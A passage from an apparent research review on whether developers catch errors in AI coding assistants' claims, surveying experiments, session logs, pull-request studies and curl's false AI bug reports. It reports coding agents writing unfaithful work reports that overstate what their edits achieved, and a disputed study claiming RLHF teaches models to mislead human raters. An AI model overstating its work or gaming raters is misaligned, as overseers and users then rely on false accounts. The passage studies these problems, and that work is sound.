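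Checks this unreliable wouldn't help much. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 10 are false. At the rates in this experiment, people would accept about 67 true claims and 5 false ones, so 7% of the accepted claims would be false, compared with 10% before checking. They would also reject about 23 true claims to catch 5 false ones.

The rates varied a lot between functions, so they may not apply to other kinds of statement. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% of people spotted the incorrect assertion, but only 18% recognised the correct one.

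Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more programmers think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmers read the written description or comment first and then compared the code with it. This habit could be a problem when a name or comment is misleading, as in the `validate_email` example. In 18 of the 29 cases where they concluded that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an input that made it fail. Seven of their 11 wrong judgements involved relying on intuition.

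### Whether explanations help

Most of the assertions in the main experiment came with a comment explaining them. Even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgement. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99) and less accurate than with an accurate comment.

People seem to benefit less from a single explanation than Alaboudi and LaToza's participants did from a pair of explanations, at least one of which was always correct. Incomplete explanations are also a realistic problem, since models often leave things out of their answers about code.

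Other results suggest that clear writing helps less than people expect. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a model rewrote Python's error messages. People found the new messages more readable, but they didn't fix significantly more bugs or fix them significantly faster. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time.

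Links to source lines might help more than explanations because they take the reader to the evidence. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues can't show whether they do, since the function was already next to the assertion. A second model could also review the first one's work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compares reviews by AI agents and humans in real projects, where developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of the humans'. The agents' rate could be lower because their suggestions were worse or because developers dismissed good ones.

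### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the whole process of checking an agent's work. They had 36 people use a coding agent to write six Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail.

People could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Each function had to pass the supplied checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

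The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They were usually confident about the 43 they didn't fix, too, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them.

One function had to add up a gym member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

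Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to see how far people got with each defect. These are the 43 they didn't fix:

| How far the person got | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but didn't realise it | 5 |
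| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the person never tested a specific risk. When a result did expose the defect, people fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. The hardest part was therefore choosing a check that could prove the code wrong. In the rule p × d × L > c, d is the chance that a check reveals an error, and people often ran checks for which d was close to zero.

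A developer could easily do the same with a location claim. Opening save(File) to see whether it saves a file is a general check, while the breakpoint test checks for the specific risk that automatic saves bypass that function.

Some participants relied on the agent to check its own code. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests written by the same AI as the code aren't independent evidence, because someone still has to check that they capture what the user wanted. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, tested that requirement themselves and found the defect.

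The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect. Only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into a single booking because it used `<=` where it needed `<`. Average confidence on that task was still 4.08.

### Signs that a check was good enough

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the fix, so the difference doesn't show that people who missed a defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

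People's confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. Developers may therefore learn more by asking themselves whether they checked less carefully than usual than by asking whether they are sure.

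How busy people looked was a poor guide to whether they would resolve a defect. When they resolved one, they spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an agent's visible failures make people more careful when checking its work, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9.1%).

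The evidence for this is weak. The figures come from 12 and 6 people respectively, and the researchers call the result suggestive. People caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure, so 50% is only a modest improvement, and most of the difference between the groups comes from the six people's very low score.

Feedback on missed defects may work better. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often (57% of cases, up from 42%), and they were more likely to recognise it.

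Some of this improvement could come from practice, or from people now knowing that the tasks might contain traps, as one participant said. Developers seldom get this kind of feedback at work, because a silent defect is one that the available tests don't reveal.

### Finding errors in self-written, generated and unseen code

People may also miss errors because they don't know the code well enough. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of a third. The researchers supplied their own solution for the third, planted errors in all three methods, and asked people to find the errors by reading the code.

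| | Self-written | Written with the chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct code among the places marked as errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into the time taken per error found, adjusted for differences between people and tasks. This came to 33 seconds for self-written code, 42 for code written with the chatbot and 87 for unseen code. All the differences were statistically significant. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between self-written and unseen code, describing people as taking 268% longer on self-written code.

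In this experiment, using the chatbot cut the average time spent writing a method from about 25 minutes to about 15, and finding the errors afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. But people who used it missed more errors, and those who copied more of its code into their solution took longer to find each one.

Memory explains part of the advantage of self-written code. People said they had found 59% of the errors in it because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code written with the chatbot. Someone checking a claim about an unfamiliar codebase has no such memory, so the closest comparison is the code people hadn't seen before. They missed a third of the errors in it, even though each task involved only one method, they had read a description of what it should do, and they knew it contained errors.

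About one in eight of the places they marked in unseen code was correct. Newcomers who check a model's claims will probably raise false alarms too.

### Whether people who check more understand more

Developers might learn a codebase while using an assistant and become better at checking the assistant's later claims. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 15 graduate students who added two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students added the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant.

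With Copilot, participants passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the task in half the time. But they scored 48% on a quiz about the code, compared with 52% without Copilot, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, which if anything should have raised their scores with Copilot.

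Some of the quiz questions were close to questions about where functionality lives. In one, students had to say which files someone would need to change to add a new error message, and in another, which function to look at if a form didn't reset properly. On the two questions about what and where to change, the students scored 67% without Copilot and 60% with it, a difference of 2 points out of 30 across the whole group.

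These questions tested what people knew after the task, not whether they could judge an answer that Copilot gave them. They also can't show whether people found the right place themselves or learned it from Copilot.

Qiao and colleagues divided the students by their quiz scores with Copilot into the highest 8 and the lowest 7. The higher-scoring group switched from writing code to viewing code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring group. They also spent less of their time reading Copilot's responses, 8% compared with 24%.

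The researchers call this switching between writing and viewing a "verification loop", but people may also view code to decide what to write next. The higher-scoring group switched between activities more often overall, 119 times compared with 71. Switches from writing to viewing also made up a larger share of that group's total, about 9% compared with 3%.

The study doesn't show that checking improved anyone's understanding. Better programmers may both check more and understand more, as the researchers acknowledge. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign people to check their code or not, then test what they had learned.

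There is better evidence that the type of assistant matters. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, then answered questions about their code without looking at it. For some questions, they had to pick out which functions existed in the code.

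The students with the agent built a more accurate game but scored much lower on the questions. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the others, despite starting with better code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. The researchers didn't assign students to accept edits automatically, so this finding has the same weakness as Qiao and colleagues' result about checking.

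A developer who lets an agent do most of the work may therefore remain a newcomer to the codebase and be no better at spotting false claims about it a month later. Neither study followed people that long.

### Models trained to win approval

Training might also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes rate wrong answers highly because they look convincing, the model could learn to give more such answers.

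In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF, with a few minutes (e.g. 3 to 10) for each answer. RLHF didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The rate at which they did so rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming problems.

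*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later cast doubt on this result. They found major bugs in the original training setup, fixed them, and reran one of the experiments on questions about texts with a newer model. The result reversed, and RLHF seemed to make the answers much more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found a similar flaw in it. About 35% of the prompts, which contained the problem and its tests, were cut off. A model can't easily learn to be right about a problem if part of it is missing during training. They describe their evidence as "not comprehensive", so the effect on programming remains uncertain.

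Even if RLHF doesn't teach models to mislead, the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

### From short tasks to large codebases

Most of these experiments used code that fits on a screen or two. Even the application in Qiao and colleagues' study is about a twentieth the size of Freemind. Short tasks can show whether people choose a useful check and understand its result, which both matter at any scale, but not how well people search thousands of functions for evidence.

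Claims that functionality lives in only one place, or doesn't exist, are probably harder to judge than the functions in *Looks Fine to Me*, where a person who thought to test a refund could settle the matter with one short run. Claims that a named file exists are easier to judge.

It is less clear how far the results for students apply to professionals. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only seven people were advanced. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their coding skills higher found errors faster, but those with more years of professional experience were slightly slower.

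None of these comparisons measured familiarity with a particular codebase, which could matter more than general skill.

The experiments also contained far more errors than a developer should expect from a good model. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. People who see mostly correct answers might check less and so miss a larger share of the errors. But one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes, and a developer about to change a payment system might be more careful.

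A more direct experiment would give developers claims about where functionality lives in a large repository they don't know, including some that a piece of functionality exists in only one place or doesn't exist at all. Most of the claims would be true and a few would be false. Only some participants would get links to source lines or a second model's critique, to test whether either helps people catch the false claims without rejecting more of the true ones.

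## Records of real use: sessions, pull requests and surveys

Records of real use mostly count the errors that somebody noticed, because real projects, unlike experiments, have no list of which claims are false. None of the records described here directly measures how often a false belief about where functionality lives goes unchecked. They count things such as users' objections, inaccurate reports and rejected changes, which are easy to mistake for the rate a developer wants.

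### What users object to

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of people working with coding agents. Developers opted in by installing a tool, made by the company Entire, that records each session and links it to the resulting code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and 16% come from Entire's own repository. The collection contains no private company code and omits sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work.

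The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18% of prompts). People therefore routinely ask coding agents how and where a program does something.

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The 46% isn't an error rate, because it may include users who simply had a new idea. Baumann and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, classify the prompts, and its instructions list both "you changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead" as examples of pushback. The model's judgment of whether a prompt was pushback at all matched people's on 79 of 100 test prompts. The published categories also don't separate complaints about the wrong place in the code from other complaints.

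However, users can push back only on what they notice. Prompts about the visible parts of a program drew pushback 74% of the time, tied for the highest rate of any topic. Users pushed back less often when they asked an agent to explain or test code than when they asked it to write code. The explanations may have been more accurate, or their errors may have been harder to notice because a wrong explanation doesn't immediately break anything.

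Baumann and colleagues also write that errors "are typically caught only when users actively inspect outputs". This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The appendix section they cite contains only the instructions for the model that classified pushback. Measuring it would require finding the errors that users missed and comparing them with those that users caught.

The logs include a case in which an agent held a false belief despite several corrections. It kept changing the wrong setting of an animation, although the user, who could at least see the animation, repeatedly told it that it was changing the wrong one.

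### Agents' reports of their own work

Coding agents usually write a short report when they finish a piece of work, and many developers read it instead of following each step. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026; not the RepoProbe team) compared such reports with the logs in SWE-chat. They call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the log or goes beyond what the log supports, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

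The team randomly sampled 500 sessions and took at most one report from each, which gave 435 reports about work the agent had done. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure for the same collection of sessions, SWE-chat. The research organisation Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of them. The two analyses presumably set very different thresholds, since Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong total in an otherwise accurate report.

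Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of mistakes agents make. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem.

| Problem | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Claimed the work was complete or correct when a required part was missing or faulty | 32.4% |
| Claimed the code handled a condition that it didn't handle | 20.9% |
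| Treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked | 16.5% |
| Gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12.4% |
| Credited work or information to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |
| Misreported the result of a check | 6.2% |
| Misreported what the agent had done | 3.8% |
| Misreported a quantity | 3.2% |

(A claim can have more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

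Agents rarely invented an action or a test result. Much more often, they made a real edit and overstated what it achieved. The table has no separate row for claims about what an agent had read, and only 3 of the 339 claims named the wrong source for a piece of information. These shares describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may not match the mix of problems in the 435 sampled reports.

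Some of the overstated claims came from agents being wrong about where functionality lives. One user wanted a card to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the card would now show the reason, but code in a different file draws the card. Another agent updated a form, built the program successfully and reported that all the changes were in place, although separate controls on the same page still worked the old way. A third raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, which had no effect on the user's searches because the interface always requested 100. All three agents had made the edits they described, so checking that the edits existed wouldn't have revealed the problem.

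Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, with averages of 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. The times exclude time the agent spent waiting for the user. They give a rough lower estimate of L, the loss from acting on a false claim, for errors that a user catches within the session. An error that reaches a finished product could cause a far larger loss.

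Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the log that came before it and guidance based on the kinds of problem in the table. They compared it with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 91% | 87% |
| Simple question | 79% | 60% |

Judging by the detailed scores, about 480 of the 2,356 claims tested, or one in five, were unfaithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, only about 3% were. The tool would therefore be a useful first filter, but the labels it was scored against came from people who read the same logs it did, and the researchers warn that both may make the same errors.

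A report can also match the log perfectly even when the agent has misunderstood the code. For example, an agent that wrongly edited save(File) to fix Freemind's automatic saving could accurately report that its own test passed.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

When an agent opens a pull request, the project's maintainers can merge it into the project or close it without merging. Four studies from 2026 looked at samples of rejected pull requests from AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The samples may overlap, and most of the pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025, so they came from much weaker agents than today's.

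Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 pull requests and could still open 562 of them. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 pull requests. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 545 by agents and 109 by people. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 that tried to fix bugs.

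None of them has a category for misunderstanding the codebase. The last column shows the categories that come closest.

| Study | Agent pull requests | Nobody gave a clear reason or properly reviewed it | Closest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% | Incorrect or incomplete implementation: 6% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Clear failure by the agent, of any kind: 36% |
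| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | Introduces bugs or breaks compatibility: 1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | Incorrect or incomplete fix, or misread requirements: 7% |

The 36% in Peralta and colleagues' study is higher mainly because it covers failed tests and other automated checks as well as reviewers' complaints that a change didn't work. Ehsani and colleagues put the 99 pull requests with failed checks in a separate category. Adding these to the incorrect and incomplete implementations would raise their figure from 6% to 24%.

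The share of rejections caused by misunderstanding the codebase could be below 6% or above 24%. It could be lower because an agent can know exactly where a feature is and still write a bug. Many of the pull requests that nobody reviewed may also have been faulty, which could make the share higher.

Another 142 of the pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample were duplicates, meaning that another pull request covered the same work. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents overlooked existing code, which Ma and colleagues measured with RepoReuse.

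Nakashima and colleagues report "wrong code location" as the reason for 1.8% of rejections, both for agents and for people. The name is particularly misleading because they define the category as putting changes in the wrong repository or the wrong branch (a parallel version of a project's files). A contributor who edits the right function but submits the change to the wrong branch would still be counted. The 1.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents edit the wrong code.

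### What happens after a merge

If a change was rejected because of a false belief about the code, a reviewer or a test caught the resulting mistake. The unnoticed defects are in the changes that maintainers merged. Rejected changes are a poor guide to these defects, which tend to be harder to catch.

Merged changes also outnumber rejected ones. Maintainers had merged 24,014 of the 33,596 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues started from. If 1% of those merged changes rested on a false belief that nobody noticed, there would be about 240 of them, and a study of rejections wouldn't find any. (The 1% is only an illustration.)

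Peralta and colleagues looked at 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in another 28 a reviewer added changes of their own. In 288 (79%) there was no visible sign of either. For OpenAI's Codex, the figure was 165 of 167. Reviewers may still have read the code in these cases, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can approve a change without comment. When reviewers stepped in, they usually dealt with missing tests, settings for automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often with the main purpose of the change.

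None of the four studies followed merged changes to see whether problems appeared later. Researchers could do this by counting reverts, which undo an earlier change, and later fixes to the same lines. These counts would also need careful interpretation, because a project may revert a good change when its plans change, and a defect that nobody has found has no fix to count.

The SWE-chat data show slightly more than whether code was merged. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote was committed, meaning saved to the project's history. But this figure measures what users and agents discarded before committing, so it mostly reflects problems that someone noticed and work that nobody wanted.

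Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool that looks for security weaknesses, on the commits. Commits in which an agent had written more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. Users had accepted all of this code, so they had either missed the problems or decided to leave them in. But a third of all the new warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside tools in their GitHub settings, and a security warning doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the codebase.

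### Review comments that point to existing code

A reviewer who knows the project can point a contributor to code they seem to have overlooked. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for comments that may do this. A program extracted the names of functions, files and other items from reviewers' comments, then checked whether each one already existed in the repository outside the proposed change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named such an item.

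For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds of a comment pointing to existing code rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). If the share were 6.5% in one repository, it would be about 8.6% in a repository ten times as large. Most of the rise seems to occur between small repositories, with fewer than about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to 3,000. The estimates for larger repositories are imprecise. Larger repositories also contain more names that a word in a comment could match by accident, but Farrag estimated how often this happens in repositories of each size and found that it didn't explain the rise.

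This fits the idea that agents miss more in larger codebases, but people's pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern. Comments pointed to existing code slightly more often on agents' changes than on people's, but the difference was just within the limit Farrag had set in advance as negligible. The comparison is also less clear because many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work in the repository and may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it.

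The 6.5% counts pointers to existing code, many of which don't correct errors. In Farrag's opening example, an agent had changed documentation about evaluating data, and the reviewer suggested making `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function in a file that the change didn't touch, more prominent. The agent's text may have been entirely accurate. Other comments might ask the contributor to reuse a function, follow the style of another module or move the new code elsewhere.

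The program also misses many references, so the true share of comments that point to existing code is probably higher. And when an agent duplicates a function that the reviewer doesn't know about or has forgotten, the reviewer won't comment on it, so the duplicate isn't counted.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Reviewers may check agents' changes less if they get used to those changes being good. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for signs of this by following the same reviewers over time. Their approval rates rose with experience. Between the first tenth of their experience and the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the average number of words in those comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5.

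Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Those whose rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. According to the paper, this is consistent with less careful inspection. But part of the link probably exists because a reviewer who asks for changes usually has to describe them, while one who approves can leave no comments.

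Agents also improved during this period, which could explain why reviewers approved more changes and left fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested for this by including the date in its analysis. Approval still rose with a reviewer's experience, and the date made almost no difference. About 65% of reviewers showed the upward trend. In overlapping repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people didn't change this way over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

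These checks make it less likely that better models explain the whole trend, but they don't rule out other harmless explanations. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks it does well and how to describe them, and may have written instruction files that prevent its usual mistakes. The changes they review later would then be better, regardless of the calendar date.

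Comments are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a reviewer can read a change closely on GitHub without commenting. Finding out whether experienced reviewers miss more faults would require knowing which of the changes they approved were faulty. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to worry that reviewers grow less careful, but it doesn't show how many extra errors get through as a result.

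### What experienced users worry about

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers before building an agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. All but one had programmed for at least eight years, and all but one used coding agents at least weekly. Their most common concerns were:

- subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21)
- losing their own understanding of the codebase (12)
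- security vulnerabilities (10)
- outdated or incorrect context (9)

The first two worries could reinforce each other, since a developer who no longer knows the code is less likely to spot a subtle bug in it. Even so, 11 of the 21 wanted the agent to check in with them only at key milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey recorded people's fears, which may differ from the problems they had experienced.

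In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people, nine of them practitioners at large software companies, about the plans that agents write before changing any code. A plan normally lists the files to modify, so it contains many claims about where functionality lives, and someone who reads it can correct wrong ones with little effort.

Six of the ten said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later or could easily undo it. This can be sensible, as with one person who spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code because they had already read the plan, so any error they missed in the plan could remain in the code.

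Two interviewees found it especially hard to judge a plan for unfamiliar code. Two others described constraints that a search of the repository would not have found. One recalled a plan that depended on a network connection the company's systems didn't allow, a restriction that appeared only in another team's internal documentation. The other pointed out that some constraints are known only to a colleague.

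Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes the agent list its assumptions and label each one by its support, such as a named file in the repository, an outside source or a test the agent has not yet run. This makes unsupported assumptions easy to spot. In an experiment with 16 developers, people asked for more changes to the program's behaviour and to how the agent would verify its work when they used the tool than when they reviewed the agents' ordinary plans. They also felt more in control, but took longer. The experiment compared how people reviewed plans and doesn't show how many false assumptions they caught.

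### Checking code against the model's own explanation

Many people who rely on AI for code aren't software developers. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024 and interviewed 14 of them. Most used a chatbot in a browser, which couldn't explore their files the way current agents can.

Eleven of the 14 said they checked code by running it and looking at the output. This works well when the error is visible in the output, for example when a table has lost half its rows. Only two described testing code with inputs chosen for the purpose.

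Four of the scientists relied on the model's explanations. One had accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this strategy circular, because the explanation is as unverified as the code until someone compares it with an outside source. If a model gets a piece of code wrong, its explanation will usually repeat the mistake. Many of the scientists had turned to a chatbot because they found the official documentation hard to use, so they were also unlikely to check the explanations against it.

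A small calculation shows how little such a check can achieve. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false, and when someone asks it to explain a false claim, it defends the claim 95% of the time. If it always defends its true claims, a claim that survives the check still has a 9.5% chance of being false. An independent check that catches 80% of errors would, as in the earlier example, lower it to about 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

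Most of the scientists were confident that they could catch errors, but O'Brien found three cases in their chat logs where they had missed one at first. In one, a camera control program had lost the lines that switched the camera on, and the researcher discovered the next day that the camera had recorded nothing overnight. In another, a researcher asked ChatGPT which of two functions to use to check that participants were paying attention. It recommended one for its style and error handling, although the two functions did different things.

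The remaining case involved a false label in the code. A researcher had asked ChatGPT for a program that processed a signal and combined events that were close together. The program included a block with the comment "merge close bursts" that didn't merge anything. The researcher accepted it and noticed the problem only when O'Brien asked about it. The comment would have misled anyone checking whether the program merged bursts there, and ChatGPT's answer about what the block was for probably would have too. Running the program on a short signal with two close bursts would have shown that it left them separate.

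## Case reports: false beliefs about code that caused harm or wasted work

A single case can show how a false belief about code passes from one person or program to another, and which check stops it. We can't tell from such cases how often this happens, because people tend to write up unusually damaging or strange ones. The open-source project curl has published many false AI-written reports about its code, so outsiders can see what was wrong with them. A trading firm's loss in 2012 is a useful comparison from before AI assistants.

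### One false report, claim by claim

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. It has about thirty billion installations, according to a rough estimate by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. From 2019 to January 2026, the project paid a reward, called a bug bounty, for reports of genuine security flaws. Such a report depends on claims about code, typically that a flaw is in a certain function and that an attacker's data can reach it.

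On 4 May 2025, evilginx submitted *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to curl through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. HTTP/3 is a recent version of the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange web pages, and can carry several streams of data at once. According to the report, a malicious server could make streams 3 and 7 depend on each other, which would corrupt curl's memory and might let an attacker run code.

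Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, and the security researcher Harry Sintonen describe what was wrong with it:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A patch turns aioquic, a Python library, into the malicious server | Apply the patch | It didn't apply to the latest versions |
| curl crashes in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` | Search the underlying libraries for the name | The submitter had cited functions that don't exist there |
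| A debugger shows memory full of the letter A | Run the attack | Nobody could, without a working patch |
| Other versions contain the code | Look up the versions cited | Their identifiers don't exist |

Searching for the function's name was the easiest check, and it did the most to discredit the report. The function doesn't exist, so the program can't have crashed in it, and the debugger output must have been invented too. The report labels that output "Expected Output", which suggests a prediction rather than a record of a test.

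A reader who knew nothing about curl could spot some faults in the patch. Its header lists nine added lines, but the patch adds five. The codes that should identify the old and new versions of the file are 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders.

Purdy reports that, when questioned, the submitter explained what a cyclic dependency is, which nobody had asked, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch, but never sent a new patch.

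Sintonen points out that finding the discrepancies takes time and a subject expert. These checks look quick only after somebody has listed them. A function could also be missing because the reviewer has the wrong version of a library, and the submitter did refer to other versions when challenged.

### When the cited line is real

Other false reports were about code that does exist. Stenberg's list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries in November 2025. Five of the titles mention `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination. Programmers know it as a common source of security flaws, so a call to it looks dangerous when read without the surrounding code.

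Two of the entries concern the same `strcpy` call in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, submitted on HackerOne in December 2023, proposed replacing the call and was closed as not applicable. The later report places the call at line 1287 of lib/ws.c and even mentions that the code checks the length beforehand. If that check works, the text always fits and the copy is safe. A search would confirm that the file and the call exist, but a reviewer has to read the lines before the call to find out whether it is dangerous.

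### What the reports cost

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 20% were AI slop, Stenberg's term for worthless AI-generated reports, and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The remaining 75% included bad reports by people and others he suspected were AI-generated, so the 20% is not the share of reports that were false or that involved AI.

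Three or four of the team's seven members each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. If genuine and worthless reports took equally long, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The team could hardly ignore reports to save this time, because one in twenty described a genuine flaw, which might affect billions of installations. A security team can do much more harm by rejecting a true claim than by spending time checking a false one.

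Other organisations may have lost money as well as time. Sintonen suspects some of them paid evilginx because paying was cheaper than hiring an expert to investigate. Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, also says the account had received payments. Neither Sintonen nor Gooding shows that the paid reports were false.

curl's bounty had been a success by some measures, paying over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025. The project first tried banning people who submitted slop, then stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Stenberg says he hopes this will remove some of the incentive to send bad ones. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls that a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March,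 still without rewards.

### Real flaws that AI tools found

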